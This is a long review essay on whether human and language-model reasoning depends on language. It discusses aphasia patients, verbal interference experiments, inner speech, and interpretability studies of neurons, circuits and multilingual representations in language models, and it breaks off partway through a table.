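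That proposal fits Baldo's card-sorting scores well, but it makes them harder to interpret. A patient who colours a banana blue may have lost the knowledge of what bananas are like, not just the meaning of the word "banana". If so, damage to the patient's concepts causes both the poor reasoning and the trouble with words.

### Losing grammar and losing word meaning

Baldo and colleagues disagree with Kean and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Baldo and colleagues accept that grammar and reasoning are independent. They object that earlier case studies used "severe aphasia" for people who had lost grammar but could still match single words to pictures well above chance. Their own most severely impaired patients can't do this, and they think such people provide the best test of whether reasoning needs language.

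In the main text of their article, Kean and colleagues describe S.A.'s and G.S.'s failures with grammar and whole sentences, but give no scores for how well the two men understood single words. The men may therefore be the kind of patient Baldo and colleagues would expect to reason well. Varley's patient, who kept many of his nouns, was similar. These cases don't rule out a weaker medium claim, that inference requires meaningful words but not grammar.

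It is hard to see how the weaker claim would work for a problem like the one about the boiler. Without grammar, the words "boiler", "pump" and "warm" do not specify which depends on which, so something else would have to represent the conditional and draw the conclusion. In card sorting, by contrast, remembering the single word "colour" may be enough to keep a player on the right rule, but the word would then serve as a reminder, and the player could have inferred the rule without words.

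Card sorting also requires people to monitor themselves and drop a rule that has stopped working. Baldo and colleagues report that card sorting was greatly impaired in the patient with impaired grammar who could work out what one person thinks another believes. So failure on this test does not imply a general failure of reasoning.

Baldo and colleagues suspect that their most impaired patients have lost the ability to produce meaningful inner speech, though they did not measure it. Many people with milder aphasia seem to keep it. In one study that Baldo and colleagues cite, 82 per cent of patients, most of whom had trouble mainly with producing speech, reported hearing in their heads a word they could not say. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* (2024), a small pilot study, found that most participants reported frequent inner speech, and one described seeing the words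 as if on a teleprompter. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who had a left-sided stroke, remembered a "dramatic silence" in her head and difficulty thinking problems through. The problem in Baldo and colleagues' patients can't just be an inability to rehearse sounds, because people with transcortical sensory aphasia can repeat speech and still sorted cards badly.

Baldo and colleagues also tested a woman with limited language but no known brain damage, which avoids the problem of damage to neighbouring areas. "Chelsea" was born deaf and had no hearing aids, language or schooling until she was 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar, and produced sentences such as "The frogs are the boy holding". She solved all the matrix items that continued a visual pattern but only 20 per cent of those that required reasoning about relations. Like S.A., she had little grammar, but unlike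 him she reasoned badly. S.A. had decades of ordinary language before his illness, so the contrast suggests that Chelsea reasoned badly because she had missed the chance to learn through language or at school. Her parents scored normally with only six and nine years of schooling, but this doesn't rule out lack of schooling as a cause, because Chelsea had none until she was 32.

### Keeping the voice busy

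Verbal interference experiments test healthy people instead of people with brain damage. Volunteers first do a main task, such as a puzzle, on its own. They then do it while performing a verbal task, such as repeating "the, the, the". Because doing any two things at once is hard, they also do the puzzle with a non-verbal task, such as tapping a rhythm, which should be as difficult as the verbal one. If the verbal task impairs their performance on the puzzle more than the non-verbal task does, solving the puzzle may depend on words.

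A second main task that has no use for words makes the comparison much safer. Let V be the drop in score caused by the verbal task and N the drop caused by tapping. Language is a plausible explanation if

(V − N) on the puzzle > (V − N) on the second task.

Suppose repeating words lowers scores on the puzzle by 20 points and tapping lowers them by 5. If the drops are also 20 and 5 when people match faces, then repeating words is simply more distracting than tapping. Evidence that the puzzle relies on words requires a larger gap between the two drops on the puzzle than on face matching, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. Kean and colleagues also ask experimenters to show that the non-verbal task disrupts something, since a control that is too easy proves little.

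An experiment can wrongly suggest that reasoning depends on language if its verbal and non-verbal interfering tasks aren't equally difficult. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes an experiment by Newton and de Villiers in which a verbal task, but not a non-verbal one, disrupted adults' performance on a false-belief test, seemingly showing that people need language to reason about false beliefs. When Dungan and Saxe matched the difficulty of the two interfering tasks more closely, both were about equally disruptive.

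Task switching provides a better case. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) summarise experiments in which people alternate between adding and subtracting. Repeating a syllable makes them worse if they have to remember which operation comes next, but not if a symbol or colour tells them. The arithmetic and the repetition are the same in both conditions, so the interference must affect how people keep track of the order. An obvious explanation is that they normally remind themselves with a word such as "minus". In a 2023 systematic review of verbal interference, Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan found the best evidence for a role of inner speech in mental arithmetic, in remembering things that people can name, and in tasks where people have to prompt themselves. The evidence was weaker for visual reasoning and for reasoning about other minds.

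One experiment bears directly on Carruthers's claim that people need grammar to combine different kinds of knowledge. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had disoriented adults search for an object in a rectangular room with one coloured wall. The adults had to combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall to choose the right corner. Those repeating recorded speech as they heard it had trouble doing this, but those repeating a rhythm did not. However, according to Baldo and colleagues, researchers who re-examined this result concluded that language was helpful but not crucial. Varley's group then gave a similar task to five people with aphasia, who could do it without intact language. The group still thought that language probably helps healthy people with such tasks. These results don't fit a claim that people can't combine such knowledge without grammar.

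### What repeating a syllable blocks

Kean and colleagues have a more basic objection to most of these experiments. Repeating syllables or single words engages brain areas used to control and perceive speech, which are separate from the language network that handles word meaning and grammar. Someone muttering "the, the, the" could still be using that network to put sentences together silently.

The objection is convincing against the medium claim but not against the working-notes claim. Inner speech seems to use some of the same muscles and brain areas as speaking aloud. Baldo and colleagues cite recordings in which silently reading the letter P activated muscles in the lips and silently reading T activated muscles in the tongue. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (2026) reports more activity in the brain areas that control speech when inner speech feels louder. So repeating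 a syllable probably makes it harder to keep notes in inner speech. But repeating a syllable is a poor test of Carruthers's proposal, because the sentences that carry thought in his proposal may be unconscious and have no imagined sound.

Repeating someone else's sentences as one hears them should occupy the language network more fully than repeating syllables, but it is also more demanding, so it is harder to match with a non-verbal task. Syllable repetition is simpler, but *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) finds that researchers use widely differing versions of it, so comparing effect sizes across experiments is risky.

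### People with little inner speech

If reasoning depended on an inner voice, people who seldom hear one should be at a clear disadvantage. Nedergaard and Lupyan selected participants from 1,037 people who had answered a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they think through problems as a conversation with themselves. They tested 47 high scorers and 46 low scorers. Both groups memorised lists of five words, judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed, and alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3.

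| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Reliable association? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in order, ordinary list | 4.2 of 5 | 3.7 of 5 | Yes |
| Words recalled in order, similar-sounding list | 3.4 of 5 | 3.0 of 5 | Yes |
| Rhymes with similar spelling, such as "bone" and "cone" | 92% | 84% | Yes |
| Rhymes with different spelling, such as "drawer" and "door" | 84% | 78% | Yes |
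| Alternating sums without a cue | 95% | 93% | No |

(Nedergaard and Lupyan tested the associations across all the word lists together and all the rhyming trials together.)

People with less inner speech who talked aloud during the memory and rhyming tasks did about as well as people with more inner speech. This suggests that talking aloud can replace inner speech, though the volunteers chose whether to talk. The result for alternating sums is more surprising, because repeating syllables does disrupt this task. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that people without a habit of inner speech have found other strategies that work equally well. Their study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a small disadvantage. It also did not test logical reasoning.

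Nedergaard and Lupyan coined the word "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025), accepts the group differences as a useful contribution but argues that they are not compelling evidence that anyone completely lacks inner speech. The criticism is fair because the low group came from roughly the lowest fifth of scorers, and a low score doesn't mean someone has no inner speech. Still, some people seem to rely on the inner voice less than others. Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues, in *Resistance to Articulatory Interference in Auditory Verbal Aphantasia*, report that people who hear no sound in their inner speech resist interference from repeated speech.

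Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which putting thoughts into words disrupted the performance of East Asian American participants, but not European American participants, on some non-verbal reasoning tasks. This is much easier to explain if verbalising is a strategy that suits some people and hinders others than if the disrupted reasoning was already verbal.

### Notes in words and other notes

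Almost all the evidence from healthy people fits the working-notes claim and gives the medium claim no extra support. People can use a word to remember to subtract, or to keep a list in order, without using it to make an inference. The best remaining evidence for a medium made of words without grammar is that patients with Wernicke's aphasia sort cards poorly. But damage to their concepts or to neighbouring brain areas would also explain this. So would the loss of useful inner speech, which is the explanation the working-notes claim gives.

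Kean and colleagues accept that people can use words to offload the partial results of a computation. They add that digits and diagrams can do this too, and that nobody knows whether language does it better, since finding out would require careful comparisons. If a sketch of the boiler and its pipes worked as well as a muttered sentence, people would still need notes for long problems, but the notes would not have to be in words.

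## Separate neurons for language and reasoning in language models

If a language model reasons in words and grammar, the units that handle its grammar should also do its reasoning, and disabling them should damage both. Studies of S.A. and G.S. tested this prediction in people. Researchers can test it more precisely in models, where they can read, change and restore every unit. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that models rely on mostly different neurons for grammar and for several kinds of reasoning. This counts against the medium claim for models, though the experiment covers only a narrow part of grammar.

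### Formal and functional competence

Kyle Mahowald and others supplied the usual terms for this debate in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including word endings, sentence structure and the meanings of words. A model uses it to write "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to do things with language, which also requires logic, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A model needs it to name the capital of France. Mahowald and colleagues defined formal competence as the computations that take place in the human language network.

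*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes a proposal that Mahowald and colleagues made when models were fluent but reasoned poorly. They suggested that models might reason better with separate machinery for formal and functional competence, as in the brain. Engineers could build in the separation, or it could emerge during training. Models have since become much better at reasoning, mostly without a built-in separation, which raises the question of whether one emerged.

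### Localizers and their problems

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the localizer from neuroscience to language models. They gave models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 equally long strings of nonwords, and recorded the activation, or output, of every unit after each layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state has 131,072 units. They then picked the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with nonwords, and set them to zero. Mistral-7B, asked to continue "The quick brown fox", produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they zeroed the same number of random units instead. In ten models, removing as few as 0.125 per cent of the units, selected with the localizer, clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while removing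 random units had little effect.

The same approach worked less well for reasoning. Units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic were especially important for difficult mathematics problems in only three of ten models. AlKhamissi and colleagues also could not check whether a model can still reason after losing its language ability, because it would be unable to read the problems.

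Hanna and colleagues doubt even the result about language. A few units in a typical model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so a method that selects units by large differences in activation will tend to pick them. Merely rounding these units' values too coarsely can severely damage a model. Zero is also an unusual value, so setting many units to zero can put the model in a state unlike any it reached in training. The nonsense about the fox may therefore come from general damage to the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues did find that their units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but in a model, as in a brain, activity alone does not show which tasks depend on a unit.

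A later paper, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), found more serious problems with the localizers for reasoning. It tested 16 models, five of which also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers removed the units that a localizer ranked highest, the units it ranked lowest, or random ones. Removing the highest-ranked units did not harm performance significantly more than removing the others, and on one set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. Units from the arithmetic localizer mattered more for questions about people's beliefs than units from the localizer for beliefs did.

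Part of the trouble may be that the localizer for beliefs had only ten stories of each kind. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 stories for each condition and did find units that mattered for reasoning about other minds. They also found suggestive evidence that models use some of the same units to work out what a speaker implies. So the boundary between language and reasoning depends partly on whether understanding what a speaker implies counts as language. But any localizer selects units only by how they respond to the examples.

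### How attribution patching works

Han and colleagues used a method that takes the answer into account. It starts from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one respect and need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To find out whether a neuron matters, one could run the model on the first input, replace that neuron's activation with its value from the second, and see whether the model shifts towards "is". This requires a separate run for every neuron, and even the smallest model in the experiment has about 1.3 million. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

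1. Run the model on both inputs and record each neuron's activation, z.
2. For the original input, compute L, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which is how much L would change for a small change in each activation.
4. Multiply the difference in activation by the gradient:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ,original − zᵢ,alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

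Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and a gradient of 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so lowering its activation from 2.0 to 0.5 should reduce the lead of "are" by about 0.6. Another neuron might distinguish "keys" from "key" just as sharply but have a gradient of zero. Its attribution is zero because the answer does not depend on it. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only roughly true in a network, so the researchers have to check it by changing the neurons' activations.

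The neurons here are units in each layer's feed-forward part, which comes after attention and processes each position separately. Han and colleagues scored each neuron at the last position before the answer, added up its scores over all the pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1 per cent, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues applied this to six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing "herself" or "himself" after a name. Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The models performed well in all four domains, so differences in difficulty are unlikely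 to explain the results.

The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both top sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where each task has 1,311 top neurons, these figures would correspond to about 300 and 76 shared neurons, while two random sets of that size would share about one. So tasks from different domains share far more top neurons than chance would produce, and even two tasks from the same domain have mostly different ones. The domains are still clearly separated, since an algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap, without knowing their domains, came close to reproducing the four categories.

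The researchers then took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values from the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains. The table gives the losses by domain.

| Domain | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss in this domain from ablating other domains' neurons |
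|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language neurons were the most selective. Ablating them reduced accuracy on other language tasks about 44 times as much as on reasoning tasks. Social reasoning was the least clearly separated, and its ablation differences were not statistically significant.

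Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model still concluded correctly that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but it made errors such as "entangment" in its text. When they instead set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote good English but reached wrong conclusions. This resembles the double dissociation in patients, but it is a single example, and the researchers disabled 5 per cent of the neurons to make the effect visible.

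Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might just reflect what a problem is about. Han and colleagues compared the neuron overlap between tasks with four measures of text similarity. Grouping tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping them by the best text measure scored 0.39. Similarity of meaning therefore explains some of the pattern. When the researchers controlled for the best measure, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons, but the effect was about a third as large as when they controlled for the other three.

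They also ran the procedure on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions right for 77 per cent of language items but only 3 to 9 per cent of reasoning items, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning item. Its neurons for language were separate from those for everything else, but its neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. The comparison shows that the texts alone don't produce the full pattern. It is weaker evidence about ability, because attribution patching looks for neurons that move a model from one answer to another, and it can find little when the model gives the same answer twice.

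Han and colleagues suggest that training produces separate neurons for language and reasoning because this prevents interference. If the same neurons handled grammar and physics, an adjustment that improved one could make the other worse. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. One explanation for specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy, since only a few neurons need to be active for each task. That can't fully explain the division in language models, because nothing in their training penalises active neurons.

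### Circuits for grammar and arithmetic

Other researchers compare circuits, which consist of connections between a model's components. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest set of connections that can perform a task almost as well as the whole model. To test a candidate, they feed the model the original input, but along every connection outside the circuit they send the signals from the alternative input. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness,

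F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the whole model's performance, m_∅ is its performance on the alternative input, and m_C is its performance when only the circuit carries the original signals. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does everything the model does. For each task, they kept the smallest circuit they could find that reached 0.85.

They did this for five formal and five functional tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for two formal tasks typically overlapped by 15 per cent, and circuits for a formal and a functional task by 11 per cent. This very small difference gives little reason to speak of a single language network. But when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, both formal and functional circuits did better on tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind.

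Han and colleagues attribute some of the difference in results to the functional category, which combines abilities that are separate in the brain. The choice of language tasks probably matters too. Five of the eight in Han's experiment depend on whether something is singular or plural, while Hanna's were more varied. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) reports that models use the same units for different kinds of grammatical agreement. So tasks that mostly test agreement should appear to share units, even if grammatical tasks in general do not.

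*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) looks more closely at one kind of reasoning, arithmetic. Five models calculated expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3, first in numerals and then in words ("two times one plus three"). They also spelled out such expressions without calculating them. The circuits for the two kinds of calculation resembled each other, and both differed from the circuit for spelling out. This makes it less likely that circuits only reflect a problem's vocabulary. Arithmetic and language circuits overlapped little and mostly could not do each other's tasks.

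Kisako and colleagues asked models which term to calculate first in 6 + 2 * 5, and gave them a matching problem about the structure of short sentences such as "many students study". The circuits did not transfer between the two tasks. A supporter of the medium claim might expect them to, because grammar and arithmetic both have nested structure. However, the circuit for finding the first term was also poor at doing the arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models may calculate with a collection of shortcuts and never parse the expression step by step. If so, a task where the model has to work out the structure would be a better test for shared grammar than arithmetic.

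They also warn that a few connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks, so low overlap does not necessarily mean that two abilities are independent. The same caveat applies to Han's overlap figures, so the ablations are the more important part of that experiment.

### What the ablations do not reach

The neurons used to choose between "is" and "are" have little to do with the boiler problem, because its solution is the same whether there is one pipe or several. For the medium claim, the grammar that matters is that of "if" and "not", which Han's language tasks barely test. One tests whether "any" or "some" fits a sentence with a negative, but none requires a model to parse a conditional without drawing a conclusion from it. The language neurons could therefore be irrelevant to logic while other neurons both parse the conditionals and draw the inferences.

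Minimal pairs also have the same subtraction problem as the brain scans. One of Han's syllogisms begins "All chefs are doctors. Some writers are not doctors." The two versions differ only in whether the question says "some writers" or "all writers". A neuron that parses the premises should activate about equally in both, so its attribution should be near zero, however much the model relies on it. The ablation has a related weakness, because replacing a neuron's value with the one from the alternative version has no effect if the two values are the same. Han and colleagues partly address this weakness by setting neurons to zero in one 32-billion-parameter model. Disabling language neurons this way lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points on the rest. But they still used attribution patching to choose which neurons to disable.

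The choice of 0.1 per cent also affects the result. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Larger sets overlap more even by chance, so this doesn't refute the separation. The ablations are more informative. In the same 32-billion-parameter model, disabling the top 5 per cent lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and about 17 across domains, so many neurons further down the ranking matter for several kinds of task. Removing only the most specialised neurons also does much less damage than S.A.'s injury did, since the models kept most of their grammar.

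A further obstacle is that Han's models received every problem as text, whereas S.A. could solve puzzles made of pictures. AlKhamissi described a way around this to EPFL, the Swiss university where he worked on the localizers. Researchers could remove the language units from a model that accepts images and see whether it can still identify objects or do mathematics. If it could, the case against the medium claim would be much stronger, because the model would have lost its language but could still take in the problem.

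Finally, Han and colleagues scored each answer as a single prediction, with no chain of thought. This is a reasonable way to study the medium claim, since it isolates the computation before any words appear. But it leaves the working-notes claim untested, because bad grammar could spoil a long written solution even if the grammar neurons took no direct part in the reasoning.

### Riley's argument that models cannot think

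In a November 2025 essay in The Verge, Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, used the human evidence to argue that we have little reason to expect better modelling of language to produce intelligence like ours. His central premise, quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, is that "human thinking is largely independent of human language". According to Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, this is bad news for companies that hope to build general intelligence on language models.

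The premise is well supported for adults, but the conclusion does not follow, because it assumes that a system that learns from language can learn only language. A pupil can learn geometry from a book. Whether a model has learned to reason or only to produce text that sounds reasoned depends on what happens inside it, which scans of human brains cannot show.

Han's results weaken the argument. If separate brain areas show that human thinking is more than language, then separate neurons are some evidence that models also do more than produce grammatical sentences, though they don't prove that models think. The arithmetic neurons might implement a set of shortcuts, as Kisako and colleagues suspect, and someone could reasonably refuse to call that reasoning. But that objection is about how models calculate, and it doesn't depend on whether human thought is independent of language.

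Riley also argues that a person without language can still think, whereas if you take language away from a model "you are left with literally nothing at all". *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to the essay, points out that a brain without neural activity is left with nothing too. It is more useful to distinguish two meanings of "taking language away". Removing all text from a model removes everything it learned from and every problem it could receive, which is more like raising a person without senses than like aphasia. Disabling its neurons for grammar is closer to aphasia, and in Han's experiment that left most of the reasoning in place.

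The reply's best point is that language and reasoning can use separate machinery and still share information. Fedorenko and colleagues, whose work Riley relies on, say that language reflects human thought. If it does, text contains information about how people reason, and a system could learn from it even if people use different parts of the brain for language and reasoning. How much it could learn this way is an empirical question. Riley has a stronger case for doubting that more text will be enough by itself, since people know how to do many things, such as riding a bicycle, that they cannot fully explain in writing.

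Lupyan and his co-authors accept that grammar becomes a specialised process as a learner gains expertise, and that models develop specialised circuits for it. But they deny that this makes other abilities independent of language. Vision is separate from language in the brain, yet hearing a word can help people see an object they would otherwise miss. A model probably uses different mechanisms to match verbs to nouns and to diagnose a patient, because the tasks need different computations. But it learned both from text, so it would be a mistake to call its medical skill independent of language.

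This defends the learning claim well, but not the medium claim. Lupyan and his co-authors go too far in saying that specialised circuits don't justify distinguishing formal from functional competence. If disabling one set of neurons impairs a model's use of verbs and disabling another impairs its reasoning about physics, the distinction describes something real about how the model works, wherever it learned the two skills.

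## Whether models represent ideas in a particular language

Han's ablations suggest that a model reasons about physics with mostly different neurons from those it uses to choose verb endings. They don't show what format the reasoning neurons use. When a model reads the boiler problem in Spanish, the hidden state at *bomba* in its middle layers could stand for the English word "pump", if the model in effect translates everything into the language it knows best. It could belong to a code common to every language the model has learned. Or it could represent something structured unlike any language, such as a position in a diagram of pipes. The medium claim fits the first possibility best and the last one worst. Researchers have found some evidence for each, and part of their disagreement comes from their methods.

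### Reading the middle layers as words

To choose a token, a model multiplies its last hidden state by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens method applies that matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe what the hidden state encodes.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the model's middle layers, the lens showed the English word "big" before the Chinese one.

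The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, where a model may encode the same idea differently than it does at the end. Gurnee and colleagues therefore developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which adds a correction for each layer ℓ:

logit lens: scores = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

J-lens: scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, and "norm" rescales it. The matrix J_ℓ records how much a small change to each number in h_ℓ would change each number in the final hidden state, at the same position or a later one. The researchers average these effects over 1,000 texts, which picks out directions that generally make the model more likely to use a word at some point, whether or not it uses the word in the text at hand.

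Either lens can only output tokens. If a hidden state represents bigness in a way common to all languages, the lens will still output the nearest word, which will often be English in a model trained mainly on English. So we would expect English output whether the model translates into English or uses a shared representation that happens to lie closer to English.

### Moving a concept between languages

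Concept patching avoids this problem by testing what the model can do with a representation. Clément Dumas and others introduced the method, and *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) used it to follow a model through training. In one example, the prompt gives five Estonian words with their French translations and then the Estonian *seelik*, which means "skirt". The model would normally continue with the French for "skirt".

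The researchers run separate prompts that ask for translations of "mill", from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. They record the hidden states at the last token of the word for "mill", from a chosen layer onwards, and average them across the prompts. Then they run the Estonian prompt again and overwrite the hidden states at *seelik* with the average. The model writes *moulin*, French for "mill". Neither Estonian nor French contributed to the average, so the patch must have carried the idea of a mill in a form that the model could express in French. The rest of the prompt, which the researchers left unchanged, made the model answer in French.

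Körner and colleagues did this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For most language pairs, patches averaged over other languages produced the intended word at least as often as an ordinary translation prompt, even early in training. The model therefore doesn't seem to have built separate concepts for each language and merged them later.

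Some of the apparent improvement from patching comes from ambiguity in the source words. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". When asked to translate it, the model wrote "avocado", but the scoring counted only "attorney" as correct. Patches from other languages didn't have this ambiguity, so they raised the score without making the model better at translating.

Patching could also succeed if models translate into English. If Spanish and Polish words both became English inside the model, the average would represent the English word "mill", and the model could translate that into French. As a control, Körner and colleagues also took patches from prompts in which the model copied an English word. If the common code were English, these patches should have worked best. They did at first when the answer had to be in English, but when it had to be in Chinese or Russian, they worked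 no better than patches averaged over other languages, and sometimes worse. This is evidence against a purely English code, though copying a word may leave a different hidden state than translating it does.

The experiment covers only nouns. Körner and colleagues cite earlier work by Lisa Schut and others in which function words often had representations specific to one language. The inference in the boiler problem depends on two function words, "if" and "not". A model could share representations of boilers and pumps across languages but not of the words that connect them.

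### English, a common code, or language in every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) describe two views on whether models "think in English". Yiran Zhao and others hold that models convert their input into English, solve the problem and convert the result back. A Chinese version of Llama used Chinese instead, so Zhao's group concluded that models use whichever language dominated their training. Chris Wendler and others hold that the middle layers work with concepts, which lie nearer to English words than to words in other languages only because so much of the training text was English.

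Zhaofeng Wu and others extended the second view in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2025), named after a theory that the brain has a hub where information from the different senses comes together. They proposed that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings near one another, even if one is an English sentence and the other is a Chinese sentence, a sum, code or a picture. Through the logit lens, the hidden states for arithmetic, code and images tended to decode to words in the model's dominant training language, as those for sentences in other languages did. Using one kind of data to change the shared representation also predictably changed the model's output for another kind. The second result is more important because it indicates that the model uses the shared space.

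The extent of sharing varies between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that respond most strongly to numbers of a certain size, and compared each neuron's responses to numerals ("17") and words ("seventeen"). In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the two sets of responses correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for randomly chosen neurons. The correlation was lower in most Qwen models. So the way these neurons encode quantity depends only partly on how the number is written.

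Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, argue that models have been moving away from English. They note that some models now do certain tasks better in other languages than in English, which is hard to explain if all their reasoning passes through English. In 20 models, they identified neurons whose removal noticeably changes the output for every sample of text in a language, then found which of these mattered in all six languages tested. Within a series such as Qwen, later generations had a higher ratio of these shared neurons to neurons that mattered in only some of the languages, and this ratio correlated with multilingual ability (r = 0.92).

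The trend is interesting, but calling it "abstract thought" overstates the evidence. Chen and colleagues measured the importance of shared neurons by how much worse the model predicted ordinary text without them. A neuron that handles punctuation or copies names could matter in all six languages without doing any reasoning. Their formula also counts a neuron as exclusive to one language if it matters in five of the six, so the ratio understates partial sharing.

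The 17-model audit shows how much such findings depend on the choice of measure. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions in Chinese or English, set the top ones to zero, and measured the damage on 44 new sentences in each language. Removing Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Removing English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

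It is tempting to conclude that English neurons serve Chinese too, as they should if models think in English. But Chinese might simply be more fragile in these models. Let s be the extra damage to a language from removing its own neurons, and f the extra damage that Chinese suffers from any removal. Then

advantage of Chinese neurons for Chinese = s + f

advantage of English neurons for English = s − f

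The second figure can be near zero or negative even if both languages have their own neurons. Adding the two figures cancels f and leaves 2s, and this sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. In the largest Llama model, the two figures were 8.8 and −4.2. The pattern also changed when the researchers retested nine models, ranking neurons by how strongly they respond to each language. The Chinese and English effects were then each significant in seven of the nine. The audit supports the existence of some language-specific machinery, but it can't establish whether English has a special role.

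Martins and Dunn found traces of the input language in every layer. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through a small Llama model with 16 layers. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens, then averaged the results across all sentences in each language to get that language's centroid. In the first, eighth and last layers, 98 or 99 per cent of sentences were closest to their own language's centroid. A classifier for about 200 languages did nearly as well in the middle layers as in the first, with an average F-score of at least 0.88 compared with 0.91 (a perfect score is 1).

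This rules out the idea that the middle layers discard the input language, but it is compatible with a common code for concepts, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a content part c, the same in every language, and a language part g. The Spanish centroid is then the average content c̄ plus g_Spanish, and the French one is c̄ plus g_French. If the content and language parts vary in perpendicular directions, the squared distances from a Spanish sentence are

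to the Spanish centroid: |c − c̄|²

to the French centroid: |c − c̄|² + |g_Spanish − g_French|²

The second is always larger, however small the language part is. Sentences would sort perfectly by language even if the model represented their content the same way in every language. Martins and Dunn compared angles instead of straight-line distances, but angles have the same problem. Their percentages therefore don't support their stronger conclusion that language is the main thing organising these layers. A model also has a reason to keep track of the language, since it usually has to reply in it.

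### Words that Claude holds without writing them

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens mainly to study what a model represents but does not write. In one test, they told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

To test whether the model uses such contents, researchers replaced one word's direction in the hidden states with another's and left everything else unchanged.

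| Task | Word in the middle layers | Replacement | Output before and after |
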